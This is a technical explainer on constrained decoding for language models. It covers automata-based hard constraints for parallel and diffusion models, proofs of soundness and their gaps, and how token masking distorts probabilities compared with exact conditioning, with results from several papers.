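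Neither constraint is enough alone. With only the required name, the top candidate is "bookation at Baan" (0.084). With only the vocabulary constraint, it is "reservation" (0.224). The vocabulary constraint also removes "reserving", a valid word that isn't on the list.

This search needs no beam. In a left-to-right model, the next token's probability depends on the whole text so far, so the weaker of two hypotheses in the same automaton state might still turn out better. In the graph, the costs depend only on the current vertex. The program can keep just the cheapest route to each combined state and still find the cheapest permitted path in the pruned graph, without listing the sentences. (Several paths can spell the same text, so the cheapest path does not always give the most probable text.)

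### The allowed words

Control-DAG builds its vocabulary automaton from three smaller ones:

$$A_{\text{vocab}} = (A_{\text{dict}} \cup A_{\text{spec}} \cup A_{\text{dyn}})^{*}$$

The symbol ∪ means "or". $A_{\text{dict}}$ accepts the words of a dictionary, each as the token sequence the tokenizer normally gives it. $A_{\text{spec}}$ accepts numbers, punctuation and special tokens such as the end-of-text marker. $A_{\text{dyn}}$ accepts the names in the current input. The star allows any number of these items in any order, so the automaton checks words but not grammar.

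The program prepares the first two automata once and stores them, but it builds a new $A_{\text{dyn}}$ for each input because no fixed list could include every restaurant and song that a future request might mention. A very long list would also let the assistant name a restaurant unrelated to the request.

$A_{\text{dyn}}$ treats each name as a single unit. If the input contains "Hong Kong", the automaton accepts "Hong" followed by "Kong", but accepts either word alone only if the dictionary contains it. Listing the two words separately would permit "Hong Hong" or a reply that stops after "Hong", the sort of fragment that a parallel model tends to produce.

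For the dialogue data, Chen and colleagues kept the most common words in the training text until they covered 90% of it. This left only 1,129 words. To count out-of-vocabulary words in the output, they used a list of 19,126 words and a spelling checker. The constraint therefore excluded thousands of legitimate words, and counting out-of-vocabulary words could not measure that loss.

### A path of suitable length

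Every extra token lowers a path's probability, so the most probable path tends to be too short. To correct this, Chen and colleagues adapted a procedure from *Viterbi Decoding of Directed Acyclic Transformer for Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation* (2022) that finds the best text of each possible length. The exact procedure was too slow because the automaton could have more than 30,000 states after the intersections. Their version follows only the most probable edges out of each state, just enough to cover a set share of the probability. A share of 0.7 left about one edge per state, so this final search can miss the best path.

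A simple formula predicts a target length *L* from the length of the input. The program then multiplies the cost of any text with *l* tokens, where *l* is less than *L*, by

$$e^{L/l - 1}$$

In the data-to-text experiments, a 40-token input had a target length of 32 tokens. A 16-token reply would have its score multiplied by *e*, or about 2.7. Lower scores are better, so a 32-token reply is preferred if its score before the penalty is less than 2.7 times that of the shorter reply. The penalty is soft because a strict length requirement can cut a sentence off.

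### Results on dialogue and data

Chen and colleagues tested the method in 2024 with a small model of 79 million parameters. The dialogue task was to turn instructions such as "confirm the restaurant's name" into a reply. In the table, the slot error rate is the share of cases in which a value that had to be copied exactly is missing, and the next column gives the share of replies with at least one out-of-vocabulary word. BLEURT measures quality by using a trained model to compare the text with a reference.

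| Model and decoding | Slot error rate (%) | Replies with out-of-vocabulary words (%) | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, greedy | 46.3 | 29.7 | 18.3 | 56.0 |
| Parallel, counting-based beam search | 0 | 19.2 | 21.7 | 59.8 |
| Parallel, cheapest path | 34.8 | 12.2 | 13.0 | 53.8 |
| … with required phrases | 0 | 11.0 | 20.2 | 58.1 |
| … with vocabulary constraint | 47.5 | 0 | 14.1 | 54.0 |
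| … with length control | 45.8 | 21.9 | 20.8 | 58.5 |
| … with all three (Control-DAG) | 0 | 0 | 22.9 | 60.0 |
| Left-to-right, beam search | 0.12 | 0 | 29.1 | 70.2 |
| Left-to-right, names forced | 0 | 0 | 22.5 | 65.6 |

Each constraint on its own removed the error it targets but not the other. The vocabulary constraint alone raised the slot error rate from 34.8% to 47.5%, presumably because many of the sentences it removed contained the right name next to a non-word. Length control alone nearly doubled the share of replies with out-of-vocabulary words, because longer replies have more room for them. Only the combination of the two constraints brought both errors to zero, and it also gave the best text quality of any method for the parallel model.

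The left-to-right model had far less room to improve, because its slot error rate with ordinary beam search was already only 0.12%. Forcing the names removed those last errors but lowered BLEU by 6.6 points across all replies. Much of that loss looks avoidable, since Deutsch and colleagues' approach of decoding freely and adding constraints only after a violation would have left nearly every reply unchanged.

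Control-DAG matched the BLEU score of the left-to-right model with forced names and was 1.7 times as fast, but its BLEURT score was 5.6 points lower. It scored clearly lower than ordinary left-to-right beam search on both BLEU and BLEURT. The automata can only choose among the sentences in the graph, and this model's graphs seldom contained sentences as good as those from left-to-right decoding.

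The data-to-text task was harder. Its inputs were facts, each with a subject, relation and object, and they did not mark which words a text had to copy. Chen and colleagues searched the training data for relations whose subject or object always appeared in the reference text, such as the subject of "priceRange", and made those values required phrases. Under greedy decoding, 39.5% of the parallel model's texts lacked a required value and 48.9% had an out-of-vocabulary word. Control-DAG brought both rates to zero, but BLEU rose only from 18.2 to 19.0, while left-to-right beam search scored 31.9. Even the left-to-right model wrote out-of-vocabulary words in 3.2% of its texts, and forcing the required values did not reduce that rate.

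### Automata for diffusion language models

Diffusion language models are a newer kind of parallel model. They start with a row of blanks, called masks (unrelated to the lists of permitted tokens in earlier sections), and fill them in rounds. In each round, the model predicts a distribution over tokens for every blank. The program fills all the blanks, keeps some of the new tokens, usually the most certain ones, and blanks out the rest for the next round. Later rounds can take earlier choices into account, which reduces the mixing, but the model still predicts the positions within a round independently.

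In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, Dang and Ermon give a minimal example of the problem. A number may be written "1." or ".1", so either position can hold a decimal point. If the program checks each position separately, it can put a point in both and produce "..".

Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *DINGO*, were the first to solve this with an automaton. For each position *i* and automaton state *q*, their program stores the probability of the best token sequence that ends in that state:

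$$W_i(q) = \max_{q',\, t \,:\, \delta(q', t) = q} W_{i-1}(q') \, p_i(t)$$

Here $p_i(t)$ is the model's probability for token *t* at position *i*, and δ is the automaton's transition function. After the last position, the program picks the most probable state from which the automaton can still accept, and traces the best sequence back from there. Control-DAG also searches for the best path, but through a graph instead of a single row of positions. The method formally guarantees only that the output can be extended to a valid text, since these models may write a long answer in several blocks.

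Suresh and colleagues also tried ordinary left-to-right masking on the parallel predictions. They asked for answers in JSON, a common data format, and counted those that followed a given specification. For one version of the model Dream-7B, 85% of answers did so without constraints, 30% with ordinary masking and 100% with DINGO. Ordinary masking often produced the beginning of a valid answer but not a complete one.

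DINGO always returns the most probable valid block. Dang and Ermon extended the approach to random sampling. For a row of *L* positions, their program works backwards and computes $\beta_i(s)$, the total probability that the positions after *i* complete a valid text if the automaton is in state *s*. At the end, $\beta_L(s)$ is 1 for accepting states and 0 for all others. Before that,

$$\beta_{i-1}(s) = \sum_{t} p_i(t)\, \beta_i(\delta(s,t))$$

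The program then goes forwards. In state *s*, it chooses token *t* for position *i* with probability $p_i(t)\,\beta_i(\delta(s,t)) / \beta_{i-1}(s)$.

Suppose the first position is "1" with probability 0.6 or a point with 0.4, and the second is "1" with 0.3 or a point with 0.7. Only ".." is invalid. Every continuation is valid after a "1", so β is 1 there, but only "1" is valid after a point, so β is 0.3. The probability that the program starts with a point is therefore 0.4 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3), or about 0.17. Ordinary masking would start with a point 40% of the time, because it checks only that a valid continuation exists, and would then force the "1".

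The positions form a chain, so a simple implementation has to process them one after another. Dang and Ermon instead combine neighbouring stretches in pairs, which takes about 8 rounds for 256 positions. This reduced the extra running time from 114% to 4%.

These are some of their results for Dream-7B, in per cent. A tool call is a request to another program and has to follow that program's specification.

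| Task | Decoding | Valid, unconstrained | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls in JSON | greedy | 86.7 | 63.9 | 71.5 |
| Tool calls in JSON | sampling | 31.2 | 22.3 | 69.0 |
| Tool calls in Python | greedy | 36.0 | 22.4 | 69.7 |
| Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid | greedy | 38.0 | 36.4 | 92.4 |
| Database queries | greedy | 72.2 | 52.7 | 53.0 |
| Algebraic word problems | greedy | 80.2 | 39.9 | 40.2 |

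All constrained outputs were valid. The constraint helped most where the model could produce the right answer but got the format wrong. For Sudoku, the automaton only required a grid of the right shape that kept the given digits, which the unconstrained model often overwrote. More than a quarter of the unconstrained database queries were invalid, but making them all valid raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, so nearly all the repaired queries must still have been wrong.

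Part of the gain came from how the method chose which tokens to keep in each round. Dang and Ermon based this choice on the model's certainty about each token, recalculated under the constraint. For tool calls in Python, the automaton raised accuracy from 22.4% to 61.5% with the model's original certainty values, and to 69.7% with the recalculated ones.

The sampling is exact within a round but not over a whole run. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a three-letter text that must consist of any number of a's followed by at least one b. The last letter is already "b", and the program fills the middle position next. The model initially gives "a" and "b" equal probability everywhere. A middle "a" requires the first letter to be "a" too, which the model currently gives a probability of 0.5, while a middle "b" allows either letter. The program therefore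 picks "a" for the middle with probability 1/3. But once the middle is "a", the model raises the probability of a first "a" to 0.9. If the model wrote freely and the program discarded invalid texts, "aab" would make up 9/19 of the results, or 47% instead of 33%. To correct the imbalance, Thimmaiah and colleagues run several copies of the text in parallel and give more weight to those whose chance of a valid completion rose after the model updated its predictions. Here, copies with a middle "a" have their weight multiplied by 0.9/0.5.

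Automata for these models also run into the exponential growth familiar from required words, because the fields of a tool call can usually come in any order. Earlier exact methods avoided this by fixing the order, which excludes many valid outputs. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DConstrain*, measured what that costs on 2,495 tool-calling tasks:

| Correct answers (%) | DiffusionGemma | LLaDA2.2 |
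|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 76.4 | 80.8 |
| Fields in a fixed order | 37.3 | 72.7 |
| Fields in any order | 81.6 | 81.6 |

The outputs were valid in every constrained run, but the fixed order cut DiffusionGemma's accuracy by more than half. The model was evidently more likely to produce other orders, and the constraint made its answers worse.

Cao and colleagues avoid the growth by keeping the record of completed fields outside the automaton. The program updates this record as it works through the positions and creates only the combinations that the current text can reach. It handled all the specifications in the test, with fields in any order. With a limit of three minutes per specification, an optimised version of DINGO could prepare automata for only 86% of them using DiffusionGemma's tokenizer and 71% using LLaDA2.2's.

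## What a hard constraint guarantees and when the guarantee lapses

All methods that enforce hard constraints guarantee that the text they return will meet the constraint. This guarantee can be proved, but only under conditions that real software often fails to meet.

### Soundness and completeness

*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls constrained decoding *sound* if every text it returns satisfies the constraint, and *complete* if every text that satisfies the constraint has a nonzero probability of being returned. Either property alone is not very useful, because a program that never returns anything is sound, and unconstrained sampling is complete.

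A partial text is *completable* if some continuation makes it satisfy the constraint. Nagy and colleagues give the example of a sum of odd integers with an even total. After "1+2", the program must reject another "+", because that would leave the even number 2 in the sum. It can accept another "2", because "1+221" is still possible.

With a finite-state automaton, completability depends only on the current state. Let $d(q)$ be the smallest number of tokens that lead from state *q* to an accepting state, or infinity if no sequence does. A shortest-path algorithm can compute these distances before generation starts. If the text may have at most *N* tokens, two rules are enough:

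- *Completion rule:* after *t* tokens, keep a hypothesis in state *q* only if $d(q) \le N - t$.
- *Ending rule:* let a text end only in an accepting state.

The proof is by induction on *t*. Suppose the start state is at most *N* tokens from an accepting state, so that the empty text passes the completion rule. A hypothesis kept after *t* tokens, in state *q*, may end there if *q* is an accepting state. Otherwise, the first token on a shortest route to an accepting state leads to a state with distance $d(q) - 1$, which is at most $N - t - 1$, so the extended hypothesis passes the rule at the next step. The search therefore never runs out of hypotheses before it has a finished text. After *N* tokens, every remaining hypothesis has a distance of zero, so it is in an accepting state. Texts that end earlier also end in accepting states, so every finished text meets the constraint.

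The ending rule is enough for soundness. Nagy and colleagues prove that decoding is sound if the check of the finished text is reliable, even if the check on partial texts is faulty. The completion rule ensures that the search has something to return.

### Running out of tokens

Most masks use a weaker completion rule that ignores length. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) gives the usual definition: after a text *x*, the mask permits a token *v* if

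$$\exists\, y : xvy \in L$$

where *L* is the set of valid texts and *y* is a string of any length. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) leaves the maximum length out of its definition of a reliable constraint and notes that most earlier work does the same.

Suppose the booking assistant has a limit of 12 tokens, counting whole words as tokens, and writes "Your table for two at Baan Thai House & Wine Bar is". The mask permitted every token, because "booked for 11:30 am" could always have followed. But the text has reached the limit and doesn't include the time.

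The full completion rule would have taken effect after "Your table for two", because the two required phrases need all eight remaining tokens. The model could not write "at", so the reply would be "Your table for two Baan Thai House & Wine Bar 11:30 am", which meets the constraint but isn't good English.

Commercial systems have this problem too. A post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini Batch API invalid JSON when finish_reason is MAX_TOKENS*, describes a request for JSON that had to follow a given specification. The output hit the token limit after 6,010 tokens, before the JSON structure was closed, so it was invalid.

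Published algorithms also handle length limits differently. Koo and colleagues prove that their automaton accepts the right token sequences, but their decoding loop stops after a fixed number of steps, and the proof doesn't cover text that the loop cuts off. Post and Vilar's search also stops at a maximum length, then returns the best completed hypothesis, which requires at least one to have been completed. Grid beam search is safer because it reserves enough positions for the required tokens that are still missing.

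*Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit et al., 2026) compared 14 earlier methods and found that eight, including Outlines, ignore how many tokens are left. Raising the token limit doesn't always help such a method, because the model may use the extra tokens to open new brackets instead of closing old ones.

### Dead ends

A dead end is a partial text that no continuation can complete. An exact mask never leads to one, but some programs use approximate checks, which can. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes an earlier method that could accept a long token because its beginning was valid, even though its end was not. In an example from *Lookahead-then-Verify*, the check replaced the detailed rules for a loop's header with "for (", then anything, then ")", then anything. It therefore accepted a closing bracket that made a valid program impossible.

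A dead end can also arise when the mask checks characters but the model generates tokens, as with the earlier token "fo", which no available token could extend to "foo". Nagy and colleagues exclude this case by requiring a vocabulary that can spell every string. Without that condition, an automaton over tokens still accepts only valid texts but may exclude some of them. In an example from Koo and colleagues, the constraint accepts any hexadecimal number but the vocabulary covers only the digits 0 to 9, so every output is valid but numbers such as "ff" can never appear.

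If the estimate of the remaining distance is too low, the search may enter a dead end, and if it is too high, the search discards hypotheses that it could have completed. Finite-state automata need no estimate, but an exact check is impossible for some richer constraints. For example, Nagy and colleagues apply their method to code in a subset of the programming language TypeScript, where every value must have the right type. No program can recognise exactly the prefixes that can be completed under this constraint. Theirs accepts all of them but also some dead ends, so it needs the final check.

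### Constraints that no text can meet

If "Baan" is missing from the allowed vocabulary, the intersection of the name's automaton with the vocabulary automaton is empty, meaning it accepts no text. A less obvious conflict arises if the assistant must never mention a rival restaurant called "Thai House". Every text that contains "Baan Thai House & Wine Bar" also contains the rival's name, so no reply can satisfy both constraints until someone adds an exception to the ban.

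A program can detect an empty intersection before generating anything by checking whether any path leads from the start state to an accepting state. If no path exists, it should report an error. Without this check, a mask may leave no permitted token at some step, or the model may write until it reaches the length limit.

In Control-DAG, the intersection can be empty even when the constraints are compatible, because it also includes the model's pruned graph. Chen and colleagues write that restoring the tokens of required phrases ensures a suitable path exists, but this fails if pruning has removed a phrase's first token from every vertex. No required value was missing in their tests, so this evidently did not happen there.

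A soft ban can hide a conflict between constraints. Suppose a program subtracts 100 from the logit of "Elara", which normally makes the name practically impossible. If another constraint's mask permits only "Elara" at some step, rescaling raises its probability to 1 and the model writes it. A hard ban would have left no permitted token, so the program could have reported the conflict.

### When the required string is inside another word

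The automaton can also perfectly enforce a constraint that is itself wrong. For comparison with Control-DAG, Chen and colleagues adapted dynamic beam allocation to their parallel model. One reply had to contain "California King Bed", "Rihanna" and "Loud", the names of a song, its singer and her album. The reply included "California King Loudd Bed by Rihanna", followed by "California King Beder" and "the album Louer Bed". Chen and colleagues counted no slot error, because "California King Beder" contains "California King Bed" and "Loudd" contains "Loud".

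The search kept its promise, since the pattern `.*(Loud).*` also matches "Loudd". In the data-to-text test, the same method never missed a required value, but 36.1% of its texts had an out-of-vocabulary word. (These were not necessarily damaged names.)

A vocabulary constraint removes "Loudd" and "Beder" because they are not words, but it allows "Louder" if that word is on the list, so a reply about "the album Louder" could meet both constraints. Numbers are riskier still. If the booking is for 1:30 pm, a reply that gives the time as "11:30 pm" contains the required string, but a customer who relies on it will arrive ten hours late.

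To require a whole word, the automaton needs the same check for word boundaries as a ban on a whole word. Let `N` stand for any character that can't be part of a word. The pattern `(.*N)?Loud(N.*)?`, in which a question mark makes the preceding group optional, accepts "Loud" only as a word of its own. The automaton for it has seven states, three of which share the second row of this table:

| State | On the next letter of "Loud" | On any other letter or digit | On anything else | May the text end? |
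|---|---|---|---|---|
| between words | partway | in another word | between words | no |
| partway through "Loud" | partway, or just written | in another word | between words | no |
| "Loud" just written | – | in another word | found | yes |
| in another word | in another word | in another word | between words | no |
| found | found | found | found | yes |

If another letter follows "Loud", the automaton moves to the state "in another word", and the name has to appear again. Digits must count as parts of words, or "1:30 pm" would still match inside "11:30 pm". Whoever writes the constraint also has to decide how to treat apostrophes and hyphens, which determines whether "Loud's" and "Loud-er" contain the word.

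Capitals and inflected forms need their own branches. One of Chen and colleagues' inputs requires "peachtree station" in lower case. An automaton for that exact string rejects a reply that starts with "Peachtree station", and the search may then have to write the name a second time. The pattern `(P|p)eachtree station` accepts both. Similarly, `run|runs|running|ran` accepts any form of the verb, and a time may need the variant "11:30am". The same omissions have opposite effects on required and banned words:

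| Missing from the automaton | Effect on a required word | Effect on a banned word |
|---|---|---|
| word boundaries | "Loudd" counts as "Loud" | a ban on "cat" blocks "education" |
| capitals | "Peachtree station" does not count | "Catatonic" gets past a ban on "catatonic" |
| inflected forms | "ran" does not count as "run" | "mice" gets past a ban on "mouse" |

A user may notice strange or missing output if the automaton is too strict, but if it is too lenient, the output will still pass every automatic check that uses the same pattern.

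### The proof for ABS

In *TRIDENT*, Collura, Tit and colleagues (2025) proved that an algorithm now called automata-guided beam search (ABS) is sound. The user writes the constraint in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. One example requires "cat" and "politician" to appear before the end of the text. The program converts the constraint into an automaton and computes the distance in tokens from each state to an accepting state. It then applies the completion rule at every step.

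ABS also encourages the model to make progress before the limit forces it to. It moves the logits of tokens that begin or complete a useful word towards the highest logit at that step. The strength of this push is

$$\alpha = \alpha_{\min} + (1 - \alpha_{\min}) \min\!\left(1, \left(\frac{d}{T-t}\right)^{\gamma}\right)$$

where *d* is the current distance, $T - t$ is the number of tokens left, and γ controls how sharply the push increases. At the end, the program ranks the finished texts by the model's original probabilities.

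The theorem states that ABS returns a text that satisfies the constraint whenever the start state is within *T* tokens of an accepting state. The proof is essentially the induction above, and it works if every required word is a single token. With longer words it has a gap, because the automaton changes state only when a word is complete. In Collura and colleagues' example, "cat" takes one token, "politician" takes three and the end marker takes one. The start state's distance is therefore 5, and a limit of five tokens should be enough:

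| Token | Recorded distance afterwards | Tokens left | Does the rule permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 4 | 4 | yes |
| first piece of "politician" | 4 | 3 | no |

The true distance after the first piece of "politician" is 3, but the recorded distance is still 4. The pseudocode therefore masks the only token that could lead to a valid text, and it has no rule for what to do next. A higher limit helps only if the search begins "politician" with at least two tokens to spare. The push makes this likely but doesn't guarantee it. Giving the automaton a state for each partly written word fixes the problem, and Koo and colleagues' composition does this automatically.

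ABS can also treat part of a word as a whole word. As the algorithm is defined, the token "cat" changes the state immediately, even if the next token is "alogue" and the full word is "catalogue".

Neither problem showed up in the experiments. With 64 beams, every sentence generated on CommonGen contained all the required concepts. In a harder version, where the concepts had to appear in a given order, ABS with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded every time. Given the order only as an instruction, OpenAI's o1 succeeded 99.8% of the time, GPT-4 83.3% and GPT-4o 73.9%. The sentences were short, so the search probably seldom came close to the length limit.

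### Valid text is not always the most probable valid text

A proof of soundness guarantees that any text the search returns is valid, but not that it is the most probable valid text. Suppose a two-token text must contain "Baan". The first token is "Dinner" with probability 0.9 or "Baan" with probability 0.1. After "Dinner", "Baan" has a probability of 0.01, and after "Baan", "Thai" is certain. A beam of width 1 keeps "Dinner", because it is more probable and the text can still include "Baan". The search must then return "Dinner Baan", which has a probability of 0.009. "Baan Thai" is also valid and has a probability of 0.1, about eleven times as high. A beam of width 2 would keep both first tokens and find "Baan Thai".

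Widening the beam helps, but no practical width removes the problem. *Syntax Repair as Language Intersection* (2025) points out that a beam is guaranteed to keep every valid text only if it is as wide as the number of valid texts, which amounts to exhaustive search.

Collura and colleagues describe ABS as sound but not optimal. In their 2026 work, they cite a proof that finding the most probable valid text is NP-hard for models whose next token can depend on the whole text so far, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. For a Markov chain, in which each token depends only on the one before, with a single required token at a fixed position, the standard Viterbi algorithm solves the problem efficiently by keeping the best route to each state, much as Control-DAG does in its graph. *TRIDENT* claims that even this case is NP-hard, which can't be right unless all NP problems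 can be solved efficiently.

Nagy and colleagues prove a weaker form of completeness for two common random sampling methods that choose only from the most probable tokens at each step. If the check never rejects a completable prefix, every valid text that the model could have written without the constraint remains possible and is at least as probable as before. Beam search has no such guarantee. When the constraint removes an invalid hypothesis, another takes its place in the beam, and the replacement's extensions may push out the text that the unconstrained search would have returned.

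## How forcing words changes the model's probabilities

A sound method returns only valid texts, but there are usually many of them, and a method can favour the wrong ones. The natural ideal is *conditioning*, which removes every invalid text and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. If *L* is the set of valid texts, the ideal probability of a text *y* in *L* is

$$p(y \mid x, L) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in L} p(y' \mid x)}$$

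Conditioning removes the invalid texts and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so a valid text that was twice as probable as another still is. Masking does this separately for each token, which can give the valid texts very different probabilities.

### Masking is not conditioning

The two-token text from the previous section must contain "Baan" and starts with either "Dinner" (probability 0.9) or "Baan" (0.1). This time the program samples instead of running a beam search.

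The mask permits both first tokens, because each can still lead to a valid text. The program therefore starts with "Dinner" 90% of the time. After "Dinner", the mask permits only "Baan", and rescaling raises its probability from 0.01 to 1.

| Text | Model's own probability | Conditioning | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner Baan | 0.009 | 0.083 | 0.9 |
| Baan Thai | 0.1 | 0.917 | 0.1 |

Masking produces "Dinner Baan" nine times as often as "Baan Thai", the text that the model considers far more probable.

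*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes five binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The constraint allows 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1. Conditioning gives each of these 17 strings a probability of 1/17. Under masking, the first digit is 0 half the time, and the mask then forces four more zeros, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2 and each of the other strings has a probability of 1/32.

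The same thing happens with real models. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and Li (2025) asked a model to complete a line of PyTorch code that computes the rank of a matrix. The most likely completion was `matrix_rank`, which the installed version no longer had. The correct function, `linalg.matrix_rank`, came second with a probability of 19%. The mask allowed the model to start with `matrix_`, because other functions begin that way, and blocked only `rank`. The model then had to finish the name differently, and the probability of `matrix_power`, which computes something else, rose from 0.20% to 57.70%.

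Bans cause this distortion too. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) asked the model Mistral-7B to summarise the history of artificial intelligence without the letter "a". With a mask enforcing the ban, the model started words that need the letter and then had to leave it out, which produced phrases such as "investiging computionl modeles". It also used Cyrillic characters.

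### The exact correction

Masking ignores how likely the model is to complete the text successfully after each permitted token. Let $h(y_{<t})$ be the *chance of success*, meaning the probability that the text will end up valid if the model continues freely from $y_{<t}$. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that conditioning gives the next token *v* the probability

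$$p(v \mid y_{<t}, L) = p(v \mid y_{<t}) \cdot \frac{h(y_{<t}v)}{h(y_{<t})}$$

This is the model's own probability for the token, multiplied by the chance of success after it and divided by the chance of success before it. In the two-token example, the chance of success is 0.01 after "Dinner" and 1 after "Baan". Before the first token, it is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109. The corrected probability of "Dinner" is 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.109, or 0.083, as in the table.

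Masking in effect treats every chance of success above zero as equal. Alpay and Senturk show that a masked step is correct exactly when the chance of success is the same after every permitted token. They also prove a limit on the error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 only if they are identical. The divergence at one step is at most the natural logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest chances of success. In the example, the ratio is 100, so the limit is 4.6, and the actual divergence is 1.9.

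Banning a rare word usually changes the model's probabilities little, because the chance that the word won't appear later is close to 1 after nearly every token. Forcing a name can change them a lot, because the name may be far more likely to appear soon after "at" than after "today".

Computing *h* is difficult because the program would have to add up the probabilities of all valid continuations, and there are usually far too many. For the graphs and diffusion models described earlier, the program can reuse work across continuations. In an ordinary language model, each probability depends on the whole text so far, so when two continuations differ in one early word, the program can reuse almost none of the work.

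All practical remedies therefore either estimate *h* or avoid needing it. NeuroLogic's lookahead and the penalty that fair grid beam search applies in advance are rough estimates of *h*.

### Drawing more texts to remove the bias

Rejection sampling, which discards invalid texts and tries again, follows the conditional distribution exactly without computing *h*, but it can take many attempts. Melcer and colleagues consider a model that makes an error at each token with probability *p*, so a valid text of *d* tokens takes $1/(1-p)^d$ attempts on average. If *p* is 1%, that is about 150 attempts for 500 tokens and about 23,000 for 1,000 tokens. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for test files for the database program SQLite, and only 2 of 500 files followed the required grammar.

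*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), which estimates the chance of success after each permitted token and refines those estimates as it generates more texts. Every estimate starts at 1, so ASAp generates the first text with ordinary masking. During generation, it records how much probability the mask removed at each position and lowers its estimates for the tokens that led there. In the example with 17 strings, suppose the first text is 00000. The mask removed half the probability at each of the last four positions, so the estimate for an initial 0 falls to 1/16. The next text then starts with 0 with the correct probability, 1/17.

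Real constraints have far more dead ends, and ASAp has to find each one separately. According to Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, ASAp can need thousands of samples before its distribution starts to approach the ideal one. In the SQLite task, 100 texts from ASAp were further from the ideal distribution than texts from plain masking.

Their own method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of techniques that start from one sample and change it repeatedly until its distribution approaches the desired one. The program writes a first text *w* with a mask. It then cuts the text at a random position, writes a new ending with the mask, and replaces *w* with the new text *w′* with probability

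$$\min\left\{1, \frac{p(w')\, q(w \mid w')}{p(w)\, q(w' \mid w)}\right\}$$

Here *p* is the model's probability for a whole text, and $q(w' \mid w)$ is the probability of proposing *w′* when the current text is *w*. The formula uses only the ratio of the two texts' probabilities, so the sum over all valid texts, which is infeasible to compute, cancels out. Every intermediate text is valid. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the distribution gets steadily closer to the ideal, provided the program sometimes rewrites the text from the beginning.

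In the two-token example, suppose the program writes a whole new text at each step. It always accepts a change from "Dinner Baan" to "Baan Thai", but accepts the reverse only 1% of the time. The share of "Dinner Baan" falls from 90% to 34% after ten steps and to 9% after forty.

After ten steps on a set of programming problems, this version's divergence was about a fifth of masking's. The researchers also used the generated files as starting inputs for a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by running software on many varied inputs. An hour of fuzzing reached 28.3% of the branches in SQLite's code with files from masking, 29.9% with files from ASAp and 33.7% with files from the best Markov chain version. That version was not the one closest to the ideal distribution, although the differences between versions were small. Matching the model's distribution therefore helped here but did not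 fully explain the increase in branches reached.

### Backtracking when a path loses its probability

AdapTrack corrects the bias while writing a single text. When the mask removes a large share of the probability, the program recalculates the probabilities of the tokens it has already chosen. It keeps each token with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old one, and otherwise goes back and picks a different token. In the PyTorch example, the model chose `matrix` with a probability of 60.46%. After `matrix_rank` proved invalid, the program lowered that probability to 0.55%, so it would keep `matrix` less than 1% of the time. Otherwise, it would go back and could choose `linalg`.

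In the two-token example, AdapTrack starts with "Dinner" 90% of the time but keeps it in only 9.2% of those cases, so 8.3% of the final texts start with "Dinner", which is exactly the right share. Li and colleagues prove that the relative probabilities of all the texts AdapTrack has explored match the model's own.

AdapTrack was tested on code completion. In the first test, a model had to call one of 419 functions in the TensorFlow library that had moved to longer names. The second test used real code from GitHub with the same functions. HumanEval and MBPP are general programming tests, for which the constraint required every value in the program to have the right type. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5 Coder 7B with greedy decoding.

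| Test | No constraint | Masking | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed functions | 7.2 | 18.4 | 54.9 |
| Renamed functions in real code | 21.7 | 35.6 | 49.3 |
| HumanEval | 65.4 | 64.2 | 69.2 |
| MBPP | 66.9 | 66.7 | 70.8 |

The largest gains came where the old and new names started differently, so that a mask detected the problem only after the model had generated the wrong beginning. In the two general tests, masking did slightly worse than no constraint, and AdapTrack did better than both. But with some other models, unconstrained decoding did best on MBPP, which Li and colleagues attribute to limitations of the type checker.

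Melcer and colleagues had earlier proposed a faster but inexact form of backtracking. Their method backtracks only after an error appears, and keeps as much of the text as a similar acceptance test allows. They tested it on a simulated model that generates three letters, each A, B or C with equal probability. When only 4 of the 27 possible texts were valid, the divergence from the ideal was 0.18 for masking, 0.05 for their method and practically zero for ASAp. The three methods ran the model 1.7, 2.1 and 3.6 times per output token, respectively. In the task without the letter "a", the inexact method produced a fluent paragraph, while ASAp returned only "History of Intelligence", presumably because it had reached its limit of 2,000 model runs.

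### Estimating the chance of success from a parser

When many requests share the same constraint, a program can learn the correction once. Özgü and colleagues did this for formal grammars with a method called SHIM. Software that enforces a grammar already runs a parser, which tracks the text's position in the grammar's structure, and a lexer, which tracks the current symbol. After "(bv", for example, the lexer's state might allow only the operators `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`.

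SHIM is trained on 1,000 texts that the language model generates without constraints and the program labels as valid or invalid. A small statistical model then learns to predict validity from the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate token. SHIM uses this prediction as an estimate of *h* and multiplies each permitted token's probability by it. The mask still removes all invalid tokens, so the guarantee of validity remains.

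On 14 grammars for short logical expressions, SHIM's average divergence from the ideal was a fifth to a quarter of masking's and about a tenth of ASAp's. The researchers limited ASAp to 100 samples per grammar because it was slow. A simple version of SHIM took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. On four database queries the results were more mixed, and masking was clearly best on one.

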